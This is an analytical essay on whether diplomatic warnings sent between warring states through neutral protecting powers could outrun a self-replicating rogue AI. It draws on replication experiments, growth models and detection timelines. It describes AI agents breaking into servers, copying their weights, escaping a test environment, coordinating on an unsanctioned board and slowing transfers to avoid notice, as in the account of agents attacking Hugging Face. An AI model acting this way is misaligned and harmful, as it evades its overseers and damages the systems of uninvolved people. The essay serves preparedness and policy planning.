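# Can warnings through neutral states keep pace with a self-replicating AI?

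## The steps between an alarm and joint action

Governments at war usually close their embassies in each other's capitals and send much of what they still need to tell each other through a neutral third state. Diplomats gave this arrangement its modern form in the nineteenth century, mainly to look after stranded citizens, prisoners and empty embassy buildings. Governments may one day have to use it to warn each other that an AI system has escaped its operators and is copying itself onto computers in both countries. Whether such a warning could arrive early enough to be useful depends on how long the governments would take to get from a first alarm to joint action, and how long the AI would take to spread beyond their reach.

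### An AI that copies itself

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and resists or evades shutdown. Policy writers more often use the term "loss of control", but they disagree about how bad a situation must be to qualify. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Two hostile governments with different definitions could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about whether there is an emergency.

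A self-replicating AI copies its own weights and supporting software to another machine and starts a working copy there. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. They do nothing by themselves, so *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only when the application code and runtime environment have also been copied, with no human supervising. A hop is one complete replication from one machine to another.

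In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) produced a chain of such hops. They gave one prompt to an AI agent on a server in Canada. The agent broke into a server in the United States, installed itself there and launched the new copy. That copy spread to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland spread to one in India, all in under three hours. The researchers had told the agent to do this, and each target had a single easy flaw and no defences, so the experiment shows that an AI agent can replicate under easy conditions but not whether it would try to unprompted. The result supersedes part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which had judged in February that models could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. An agent that breaks into its servers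 doesn't have to pass such checks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is relevant to what agents are inclined to do. It examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking the AI platform Hugging Face, coordinating on an unsanctioned message board.

### Why one side cannot finish the job

Air and colleagues point out that once an agent spreads by itself, defenders have to disable every copy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when copies are running on many organisations' machines, no single party has the power to shut them all down. Friendly countries can coordinate a shutdown by telephone. Between enemies, each government can give orders only to the hosting companies and network operators on its own territory.

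Partial success does not last, either. Gruetzemacher divides the response to an incident into containment, which stops the AI from operating and spreading freely, and neutralisation, which removes it. He warns that governments that lift containment before neutralisation is complete will have to start again. An AI that resists removal may leave dormant copies on scattered devices. Even a state that cleaned every computer it owned could be reinfected when it reconnected to a world where its enemy's computers were still running the AI.

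A belligerent could try to deal with the enemy's machines by force, either hacking them or bombing the data centres. According to Gruetzemacher, states must either coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty, and states at war are already violating it. But an attacker would have to find the copies on networks that the enemy is defending. The enemy would have no reason to see this as anything but another attack, so it would protect and restore the machines it ought to be switching off. Force might therefore remove some copies, but it is a poor way to remove all of them.

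The containment threshold is the number of running copies above which the available measures can no longer shut them all down. It depends on who is acting. Two governments working together may be able to clear a large number of machines, but one government acting alone fails, in principle, as soon as a single copy is running on a computer it cannot reach.

### Speaking through a neutral

An intermediary is a third state or person that carries messages between two parties who do not speak directly. The most formal kind is the protecting power, a neutral state with a mandate to represent one state's interests in another when the two have no diplomatic relations. Welti (2026), in *Switzerland’s former ambassador to Iran*, traces the modern institution to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and argues from experience that someone must be able to speak to both sides even during fighting. Switzerland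 has represented American interests in Tehran since 1980, and Pakistan represents Iranian interests in Washington.

The legal basis is the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961). Under Article 45, a state that has broken off relations may entrust its interests to a third state that the receiving state finds acceptable. Article 27 lets an embassy communicate with its own government in code, but it may operate a radio transmitter only if the host consents. Article 41 directs an embassy's official business to the host's foreign ministry "or such other ministry as may be agreed". Without a prior agreement, a neutral diplomat delivers a warning about computers to officials who deal with treaties and consular cases, and they have to work out who should receive it.

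A protecting power carries messages and looks after interests, while a mediator also works on the substance of the dispute. The *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1907) describes the mediator's part as reconciling opposing claims. Under Article 5, that role ends once a party or the mediator declares that the mediator's proposed settlement is not accepted. Mediation under the convention is only advisory, and accepting it does not stop the fighting unless the parties agree otherwise. Laurent Goetschel, who directs the peace institute Swisspeace, says in Swissinfo's *Where Switzerland stands on the Iran war* that Switzerland is "essentially a postman" between Washington and Tehran rather than a mediator.

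One country can both serve as a protecting power and host negotiations. Welti notes that Pakistan hosted the American-Iranian negotiations of 2026 while serving as Iran's protecting power. Switzerland also hosted talks between the two countries that June, which the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA, 2026) linked to the trust built up under its mandate. A trusted go-between gets an urgent warning heard quickly, but officials who have spent weeks trading proposals through the same people may mistake the warning for an opening bid.

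### The time budget

Seven things have to happen between the first sign of trouble and joint action.

1. Detect. Someone notices odd behaviour on a network and establishes that an AI is copying itself, as opposed to ordinary malware or an enemy operation.
2. Decide to tell the enemy. Leaders accept that a warning will reveal a weakness, and perhaps also how they found it.
3. Draft. Engineers and officials write something the other side can use and that gives away as little else as possible.
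4. Relay. The intermediary takes the message across. Relay time runs from the moment the sender hands the message over until the other side's responsible official has it, so a paper lying in the wrong ministry is still in transit.
5. Authenticate. The recipients check that the message really comes from the enemy government and that its contents are believable.
6. Decide. Once the recipients accept the message as genuine, someone with authority orders a response.
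7. Act. Operators on both sides disconnect or shut down machines, and the measures take effect.

Written as a sum, the time budget is

T = t(detect) + t(disclose) + t(draft) + t(relay) + t(authenticate) + t(decide) + t(act)

where t(disclose) stands for the decision to tell the enemy, and t(decide) starts only when authentication has ended, so that the sum counts no hour twice. Decision time, the whole stretch from receipt of the message to the order, is t(authenticate) + t(decide). The channel is fast enough if T < S, where S is the time the AI takes to reach the containment threshold.

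Both quantities have to start from the same moment. If the AI has been copying itself for some time before anyone notices, that time must be subtracted from S. A government that measured only from its own alarm to its own order would miss both this earlier period and any delay after the order. The sum also slightly overstates the delay, because some steps can overlap. Officials can, for example, draft a message while their leaders are still arguing about whether to send it. The warning state may also slow the spread and lengthen S by shutting down infected machines at home, although it still needs the other side's help to stop the spread completely.

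Since the delays add up, the longest ones matter most. Cutting the relay from an hour to a minute barely shortens the total if leaders take two days to agree to send anything. In some cases, even an instant channel might be too slow. Gruetzemacher allows that some losses of control could unfold faster than human decision cycles, and S would then be shorter than the time needed for the two decisions alone.

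Three remedies would shorten different steps. A standing procedure, agreed before a crisis, fixes what each side reports, in what form, to whom and how fast. It mainly shortens drafting and relay, since the form and the addressee are already settled. Pre-delegated authority lets named officials take listed actions without asking their leaders first, which shortens the two decisions. A technical liaison is a specialist posted permanently at the channel to explain, question and confirm technical messages. The liaison mainly speeds up authentication, because a neutral diplomat can vouch for who handed over the paper but usually cannot say whether its contents make sense.

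### Warning, request, bargain

How long these steps take depends heavily on what the sender wants. A bare warning tells the other side that a rogue AI is loose and how to recognise it. A request asks the recipient to take a specific action, such as disconnecting a particular data centre. In a negotiated bargain, the two sides agree on what each will do in return for the other's actions, and perhaps on how each will check on the other.

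| Message | What the sender needs back | Trips across the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | Nothing, though an acknowledgement helps | One |
| Request for a specific action | A yes or no, and later a confirmation | Two or three |
| Negotiated bargain | Terms that both governments accept | Many |

Every trip repeats the middle steps of the time budget, in which someone drafts a message, the intermediary relays it, and the recipients authenticate it and decide what to do next. If each trip took six hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, a warning would take six hours, a request and its answer twelve, and a bargain with five offers and five replies sixty. Real bargains take longer because each reply is a political decision. The FDFA's *Switzerland's good offices* (2025) describes mediation as a long-term process of building trust and finding compromises, and gives as one example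 the talks in Mozambique that Switzerland supported from 2017 to 2019. L'Orient Today reported that in June 2026, even under the pressure of a war and a closed shipping lane, the mediators between the United States and Iran announced a roadmap for reaching a final deal within 60 days.

A warning is quick to send but weak, because it leaves recipients to work out their own response, and they may do too little or act at the wrong time. A request for a particular action is more useful but also much more suspicious, since an enemy who wanted to cripple a country's computing would ask for the same thing. Sending the warning immediately and the request afterward keeps the request from delaying the warning. Bargaining belongs before the crisis, when there is still time to negotiate, or after it.

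### An invented case

Suppose that Arland and Beskia are at war and that Corvia, a neutral state, is the protecting power for Arland in Beskia. An engineer at a hosting company in Arland finds a server running a model that no customer installed. The model has copied itself to other machines, some of them at Beskian addresses. The company calls the national cyber agency, whose analysts spend some time ruling out a Beskian attack (detect). Ministers argue over whether Beskia would exploit the news, then agree to pass it on (decide to tell the enemy). The analysts want to include everything they know, the intelligence service wants to cut half of it, and they settle on one page (draft).

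An Arlander official hands the page to the Corvian ambassador. The Corvian foreign ministry sends it in code to its embassy in Beskia, where a diplomat asks for an urgent appointment. A night-duty officer at the Beskian foreign ministry accepts the page and starts looking for someone who understands it. The relay ends when the head of Beskia's cyber agency receives the page.

She does not believe the warning. Arland has every reason to want Beskian servers switched off, and the page does not identify the model's files precisely enough for her staff to search for them, so she asks for that detail. The Corvian diplomat cannot supply it, so her question goes back to Arland and the answer returns by the same route, making three trips across the channel instead of one (authenticate). Her staff then find the files on a Beskian university's machines. She cannot order private companies offline, so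 she wakes a minister who can (decide). Operators in both countries begin disconnecting machines (act). The Beskian operators' list of addresses dates from the night Arland's analysts wrote the page, so they will have to find any copies made since then themselves.

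## Estimating how fast a self-replicating AI could spread

Until 2026 nobody had measurements from which to estimate S, the time a rogue AI needs to reach the containment threshold. In November 2024 the evaluation group METR described what it called rogue replication. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Tests at the time covered only parts of the process. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks on obtaining resources, copying weights out of the system that holds them, starting a copy on other computers and keeping it running there. They concluded that none of the five leading models they tested was a credible threat, but that the models could do many of the parts and were improving rapidly. These results can't be used to estimate speed, because no model had to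 complete the whole sequence in one run.

Agents can now complete the whole sequence in a laboratory. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although the institute saw no model attempt replication spontaneously. Despite the rise in measured ability, Anthropic has removed autonomous replication from its list of capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

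### The Palisade measurements

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security lab, conducted more than 1,000 runs, of which the chain of copies from Canada to India was a small part. In a standard run, they told a model on one server to gain control of a second and set up a complete working copy there without human help. They tracked each run through eight milestones and counted it as a success only if the new copy answered queries. They tested separately whether that copy could go on to attack another machine.

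In the experiment, open-weight models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure skill at breaking into computers and installing software, but not whether either model could get its own weights out.

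| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies, out of runs without a refusal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
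| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |

The table's rates exclude refusals, which raises them substantially, since GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. These are the right rates for estimating S because an AI that is already spreading has, by assumption, stopped refusing. They are still rough. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%.

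Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. The chain of three hops across four machines on three continents took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a hop. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives an average of about 50 minutes per successful hop.) The 54-minute figure is the best available for a complete hop between real servers in different countries, but it comes from a single chain in which every hop worked.

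In a larger series, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The copies still gained full control of their targets in well over 90% of those later runs. Most failures came at the next step, where the agent was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying. No second agent started in 111 of the 197 runs that got that far. Each hop had a different target, so the decline may be due to differences between the machines rather than damage to the copies. The model also began refusing again, declining 327 of 421 third-hop runs, apparently because of the target's name.

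The targets were easy, and Air and colleagues also gave the agent the address of each one, so the 54 minutes exclude the time a real outbreak would spend finding victims. A victim also needs graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models, with enough memory to hold the model's weights. Qwen3.5-122B needed two top-end data-centre GPUs, and Qwen3.6-27B needed one. Few internet-facing servers have such hardware, and the researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding some that are also reachable and vulnerable.

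### From one copy to a thousand

Suppose that N copies are running, and that each spends one hop time, T_hop, trying to set up a copy on one new machine. (T_hop is a different quantity from T, the total in the time budget.) If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the N copies produce pN new ones on average, so the total grows from N to N(1 + p). A period of t hours holds t/T_hop such rounds. Starting from N0 copies, this gives

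N(t) = N0 × (1 + p)^(t / T_hop)

With a hop time of 54 minutes, one copy multiplies as follows.

| Success rate p | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time | Time to 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | 10.7 hours | 4.4 days |
| 0.33 | Qwen3.6-27B, first hop | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 0.81 | Claude Opus 4.6 installing Qwen | 63 minutes | 10.5 hours |
| 1 | Every attempt succeeds | 54 minutes | 9 hours |

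Once p is high, raising it further saves little time, whereas halving the hop time halves every figure in the last two columns. Small changes in hop time also greatly change the number of copies at any given hour. The Decoder reports that in Palisade's public simulator, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours with unlimited targets, a figure Palisade calls an upper limit. The formula gives the same result at p = 0.81 with 45-minute hops, but only 2,700 copies with 54-minute hops. The time needed to reach 13,000 copies differs much less, 12 hours against 14.4, which is a good reason to plan around times rather than numbers of copies.

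Solving the formula for time gives S directly. If C is the containment threshold,

S = T_hop × ln(C / N0) / ln(1 + p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody knows C, but the logarithm makes that ignorance less damaging than it sounds. Raising the threshold from 1,000 copies to 10,000 adds only 7 hours at p = 0.33, and 3.5 hours at p = 0.81. The number of copies already running at the start enters in the same way. If the first alarm comes when there are 100 copies, 7 of the 22 hours are left.

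The formula depends on several simplifications:

- Every copy works without a break, on one target at a time.
- A failed attempt takes as long as a successful one.
- New copies are as capable as the copy that made them.
- Suitable machines never run out, and no two copies pick the same one.
- Nobody shuts anything down.

The row for Opus also combines one model's success rate with another model's hop time. N(t) is an average, and luck matters only while there are few copies. For example, a single copy with p = 0.33 has a 30% chance of failing three times in a row, which would delay the whole curve by almost three hours.

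Without the last simplification, defenders remove a share d of all copies in every round. The number of copies then multiplies by (1 + p)(1 − d) each round, so it shrinks only when d is larger than p/(1 + p). At p = 0.33, defenders must find and shut down about a quarter of all running copies every 54 minutes, and at p = 0.81 about 45%. At the 6% success rate, about 6% per round would be enough.

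The same reasoning gives an estimate of how much time one country at war can gain by acting alone. Suppose the suitable machines are split evenly between two warring countries, and one government shuts down every copy on its territory as soon as it appears. Copies in the other country then lose half of the new copies they make. The time to reach 1,000 copies rises from 10.5 hours to 18 at p = 0.81, and from 22 hours to 41 at p = 0.33. Even perfect enforcement at home would not quite double S, and a real government would gain less.

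### When suitable machines run out

If only K machines are both suitable and reachable, and N of them already have copies, an attempt aimed at random finds a machine without a copy with probability 1 − N/K. Each round therefore adds pN(1 − N/K) copies instead of pN. For K = 1,000 and p = 0.81, again with 54-minute hops, growth with and without this limit compares as follows.

| Hours since the first copy | Copies with unlimited machines | Copies with 1,000 machines |
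|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 19 | 19 |
| 9 | 377 | 309 |
| 13.5 | 7,300 | 990 |
| 18 | 142,000 | 1,000 |

A limited stock of machines hardly slows the early spread, but it caps the number of copies. If the cap is below the containment threshold, the governments can still shut them all down however late they begin. If the threshold is only a few hundred copies, a cap of 1,000 gives the governments almost no extra time.

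Scarcity also makes each copy search longer for a suitable machine, which this curve leaves out. Adding ten hours of searching to every attempt lengthens the hop time to 10.9 hours. At p = 0.33, the first thousand copies would then take 11 days instead of 22 hours. No measurement supports the ten-hour figure, but searching could easily take longer than all the steps Palisade timed combined.

### Moving the weights

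Weights are large files, and moving them takes time however skilled the AI is at hacking. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B came to about 119 GB (952 gigabits), which would take about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. The largest open models are far bigger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists Moonshot's Kimi-K2 with 1 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), which would take up 1 TB at one byte each.

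| Size of weights | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

A bigger model therefore spreads more slowly, because it takes longer to transfer and fewer machines can run it. Transfer time matters less for small models. Qwen3.6-27B, which made the intercontinental chain, would take up 27 to 54 GB, depending on whether each parameter is stored in one byte or two. Copying that much data takes four to seven minutes at 1 Gbit/s, so if the connections were about that fast, most of each 54-minute hop was spent getting into the next machine, installing software and starting the model.

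Network operators could slow the spread by limiting large transfers to 100 Mbit/s, which would by itself push the hop time of a 119 GB model past two and a half hours. They would have to limit downloads as well as uploads, because in some runs the agent noticed that the weights were publicly available on Hugging Face and fetched them from there, though Air and colleagues had not suggested it.

Ordinary worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help, have no such burden. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was 376 bytes long. By the usual estimates, it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable servers within ten minutes. In 2017, WannaCry, a worm of a few megabytes, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days.

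The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 300 million times the size of Slammer, but size explains only part of the difference in speed. Slammer fitted into a single network packet, which an infected machine sent to random addresses without waiting for a reply. Any vulnerable server that received the packet was infected at once. An AI agent has to study each target and work out a way in, then move the weights, install the software and load the model, and it can do this only where there is suitable hardware. But an agent is much harder to shut out, because it can look for another way in when one is closed. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and fixing the few flaws they exploit has so far been enough to stop one.

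### Two slower results

In the experiment closest to a real network, an AI-driven worm spread much more slowly than Palisade's figures imply. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released the worm into an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 machines, from servers to small connected devices. The worm had to discover both the machines and their weaknesses. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to about 20 machines on average, or 62% of the network. It took about five days to reach half the network, or about 17 machines. With Palisade's figures for Qwen3.6-27B, the growth formula would produce 17 copies in nine hours.

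The number of infected machines also grew roughly in a straight line before levelling off, whereas the formula predicts accelerating growth. One likely reason is that copies on machines without a GPU could not run the model and sent their queries to machines that could, so more copies meant more demand for limited GPU capacity. Each target took hundreds of calls to the model. If this explanation is right, the p and T_hop of a large outbreak would depend more on the number of captured GPUs than on the number of infected machines.

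Guan and colleagues used a 2025 model small enough to run on one GPU, and a worm with a better model would spread faster. But the test also made spreading easier, because every machine had at least one flaw and could reach every other machine, and nothing defended the network. During the main runs, the researchers served the model from a shared pool of GPUs, and they warn that this may have made their times too short. In a separate test on real GPU machines, the worm set up the model and launched a complete copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts.

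In the newest work, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report experiments at Anthropic and estimate that small models could be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. At three days per doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in a month.

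The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes a test in which a model of 26 billion parameters, split across 15 TV boxes, produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second. At that rate, a thousand tokens take about 43 minutes, and if breaking into one device took 100,000 tokens, it would take about three days. But there are a great many such devices, and there is no central place from which to switch them off.

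The evidence for copying is weaker. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight machines of a small test network in four of five trials, but the machines accepted connections without a login, and the model directing the operation ran on a separate server. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication and no hacking. Kurtzer has a point about self-replication, since the model directing the operation never moved. Zhou and Freeman themselves call the tests simplified, and they have not observed the doubling time they expect.

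### The case for slow spread

The difficulty of getting hardware is the strongest reason to expect a slow spread. The GPU types that Guan and colleagues used belong to classes that have sold in the millions, but most of those chips sit in data centres whose owners have strong reasons to guard them. An AI could rent machines instead of stealing them, but it would need money. Air and colleagues put the price of running Qwen3.6-27B at one to two dollars an hour, so a thousand rented copies would cost up to 2,000 dollars an hour. Stolen machines would cost the AI nothing, but their owners are using them, and somebody may notice when a busy GPU slows down.

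An AI trying to survive also has reasons to spread slowly. Copying a model produces large transfers, unusual GPU activity and network scans, which defenders can look for. Limiting a 119 GB transfer to 10 Mbit/s would attract less attention but take 26 hours. An AI avoiding detection this way might take weeks to make a thousand copies, but the delay doesn't help the two governments if nobody notices until it has made them.

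### The case for fast spread

Success rates have been rising quickly. Claude Opus's rate rose from 6% to 81% between two releases nine months apart, and developers have since released stronger models. Some of the remaining failures look easy to fix. Of the 47 first-hop runs with Qwen3.5-122B, 30 ended with full control of the target but only 9 with a working copy. In 15 of those 21 failures, the second agent never started. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to interrupted transfers and to agents running out of working memory, and they had not tried to tune the software around the models. Hardware requirements are falling too, and they say the 27-billion-parameter model already fits on the best consumer graphics cards.

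An agent can also attack k machines at once, in which case each copy produces kp new copies per round. With five targets and p = 0.33, the time to 1,000 copies drops from 22 hours to 6.4, provided the machine can handle the extra work without slowing down. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, copies also helped one another by sharing stolen passwords and dividing the targets among themselves. Recent security patches would offer limited protection, because the worm could read newly published warnings and act on them. On machines with flaws that became public after the model's training had ended, 41 of 67 attempts gained full control.

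A self-replicating AI might spend most of each hop searching for vulnerable GPU servers, but someone who launched it deliberately could remove that delay by giving it a list of them, as Palisade did. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using such agents than about an AI acting by itself.

A sensible value of S for the time budget is 10 to 22 hours. This range is pessimistic today, since the worm that had to find its own way around a network took five days to reach 17 machines. But better models and faster chips will shorten that time while enemies negotiate an agreement, which could take years.

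## The delay before a warning is sent

The first two steps of the time budget, detecting the AI and deciding to tell the enemy, could take much of those 10 to 22 hours, with a company's report to its government in between. Logs and duty records show afterwards where the time went. The time spent noticing runs from the first hostile log entry to the first alarm, and the time spent investigating runs from that alarm to a firm identification. The records from one real incident are good enough to measure both.

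### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. The agents were looking for the test's answers rather than trying to spread, and OpenAI could stop them by stopping the test, so the incident is evidence about detection, not replication.

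OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks. Around 26 May a team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June the on-call staff traced a burst of network scanning to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone had taken administrator control of the server the agents fetched software from, and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July. The two companies' accounts give the rest of the sequence (times in UTC).

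| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives up secret credentials to an agent |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
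| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Press reports describe a four-day attack, counting from 9 July. According to the IT firm noze, in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, but the agents spent the first two days escaping OpenAI's test environment, setting up their communications and scouting.

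Hugging Face noticed the break-in within about two and a half days. OpenAI took more than eight days, or 54 counting from its team's first sighting in May. An unknown intruder in a company's live systems looks hostile, but at OpenAI much the same behaviour looked like a hacking test going well. OpenAI's tools raised alarms, but the people who read them did not understand what they meant.

Even two and a half days was a long time, given that the agents went from running code in a single container to administrator rights over several groups of servers in under 13 hours (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts' severity ratings stayed too low and nobody put the signals together in time. Most of the break-in also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face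 has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Working out what had happened took even longer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff used AI tools to analyze the attack logs in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. A national cyber agency that had not prepared such a model could lose time in the same way during an outbreak.

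On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. A warning sent that day could have described the intruder's behaviour but not the files to search for, the detail that Beskia's cyber agency had to ask for in the invented case. The companies identified the model partly by luck. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's server name. Each company held half of the evidence, and probably neither would have asked the other if their countries had been at war.

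OpenAI took five and a half hours after the 19 July alert to stop the first tests, even though it owned the machines. In the meantime, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a storage service. Ten days after the alert, OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a little-used version of a related model.

OpenAI is extending software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and after the most severe alerts it expects them to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. An hour from odd behaviour to a pause would fit easily into S. But the monitoring only works while the AI is running on its developer's machines, so it would not cover a copy on a hijacked server.

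### How long intruders stay hidden

For break-ins in general, the usual measure is dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects it. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, gives a global median of 14 days, up from 11. That median combines criminal groups that sought immediate impact with spies and insiders who hid on devices that nobody monitored. An AI trying to survive has more in common with the spies, so a single copy may go undetected for longer than 14 days.

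An outbreak consists of many copies, however, and each is another chance of discovery. Suppose that every copy runs the same constant risk, such that half of all single intrusions come to light within D hours, and that the number of copies grows from one at a rate of r = ln(1 + p)/T_hop per hour. There is then an even chance that somebody has noticed at least one copy by the time the total reaches

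N = 1 + rD

Mandiant's figure of 14 days gives D = 336 hours. With 54-minute hops and p = 0.33, N is about 107. The AI reaches that number of copies after 15 hours, 7 hours before the thousandth copy. At p = 0.81, N is about 222, and the AI reaches it after 8 hours, little more than 2 hours before the thousandth copy.

This estimate is rough and probably optimistic. The first owner to notice a copy will see what looks like an ordinary break-in, and will still have to find out that the intruder is an AI and that there are a hundred other copies elsewhere. Hugging Face needed another week to learn whose agents it was dealing with. If an investigation took even one day, both outbreaks would pass a thousand copies before it ended.

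### From the company to its government

Companies that recognise the problem still have little guidance on when to call for help. In a study for the research institute RAND, Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and models may behave differently when tested. Anyone can also run an open-weight model where no developer is monitoring it.

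The same study found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's on-call staff faced this kind of problem on 27 June, when they had most of the relevant facts and judged that the test could continue. The RAND researchers want developers to set and rehearse escalation rules, and governments to consider mandatory reporting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming and deception. These may help a developer who can study the model, but a hosting company mostly sees network traffic and processor use.

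Some governments already set reporting deadlines. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the Chinese standards body TC260 has adopted for AI a four-stage emergency framework already used for natural disasters and public health incidents. The Chinese deadlines below come from the country's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which have been in force since November 2025 and cover incidents above a set level of severity.

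| Rules | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Companies that have signed it | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
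| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | 4 hours for most companies; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

Only the Chinese deadlines fit inside S. At p = 0.33, the number of copies grows about 3.6-fold in four hours and about 2,000-fold in 24, if there are enough machines. The American and European rules give regulators a record of what went wrong and were not designed to start an emergency response. The deadlines are upper limits, and a frightened company can call at once.

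Under the EU code, the reporting period also starts late, only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI found evidence of this on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the break-in began. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the EU's rules may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI blames, so even that deadline might not have applied.

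SB 53 has a wider gap. A loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI quietly copying itself between servers might meet neither test. The two American laws also bind only developers, so neither requires a hosting company to report a stranger's model it finds on its machines. China's rules cover hosting companies because they apply to network operators generally.

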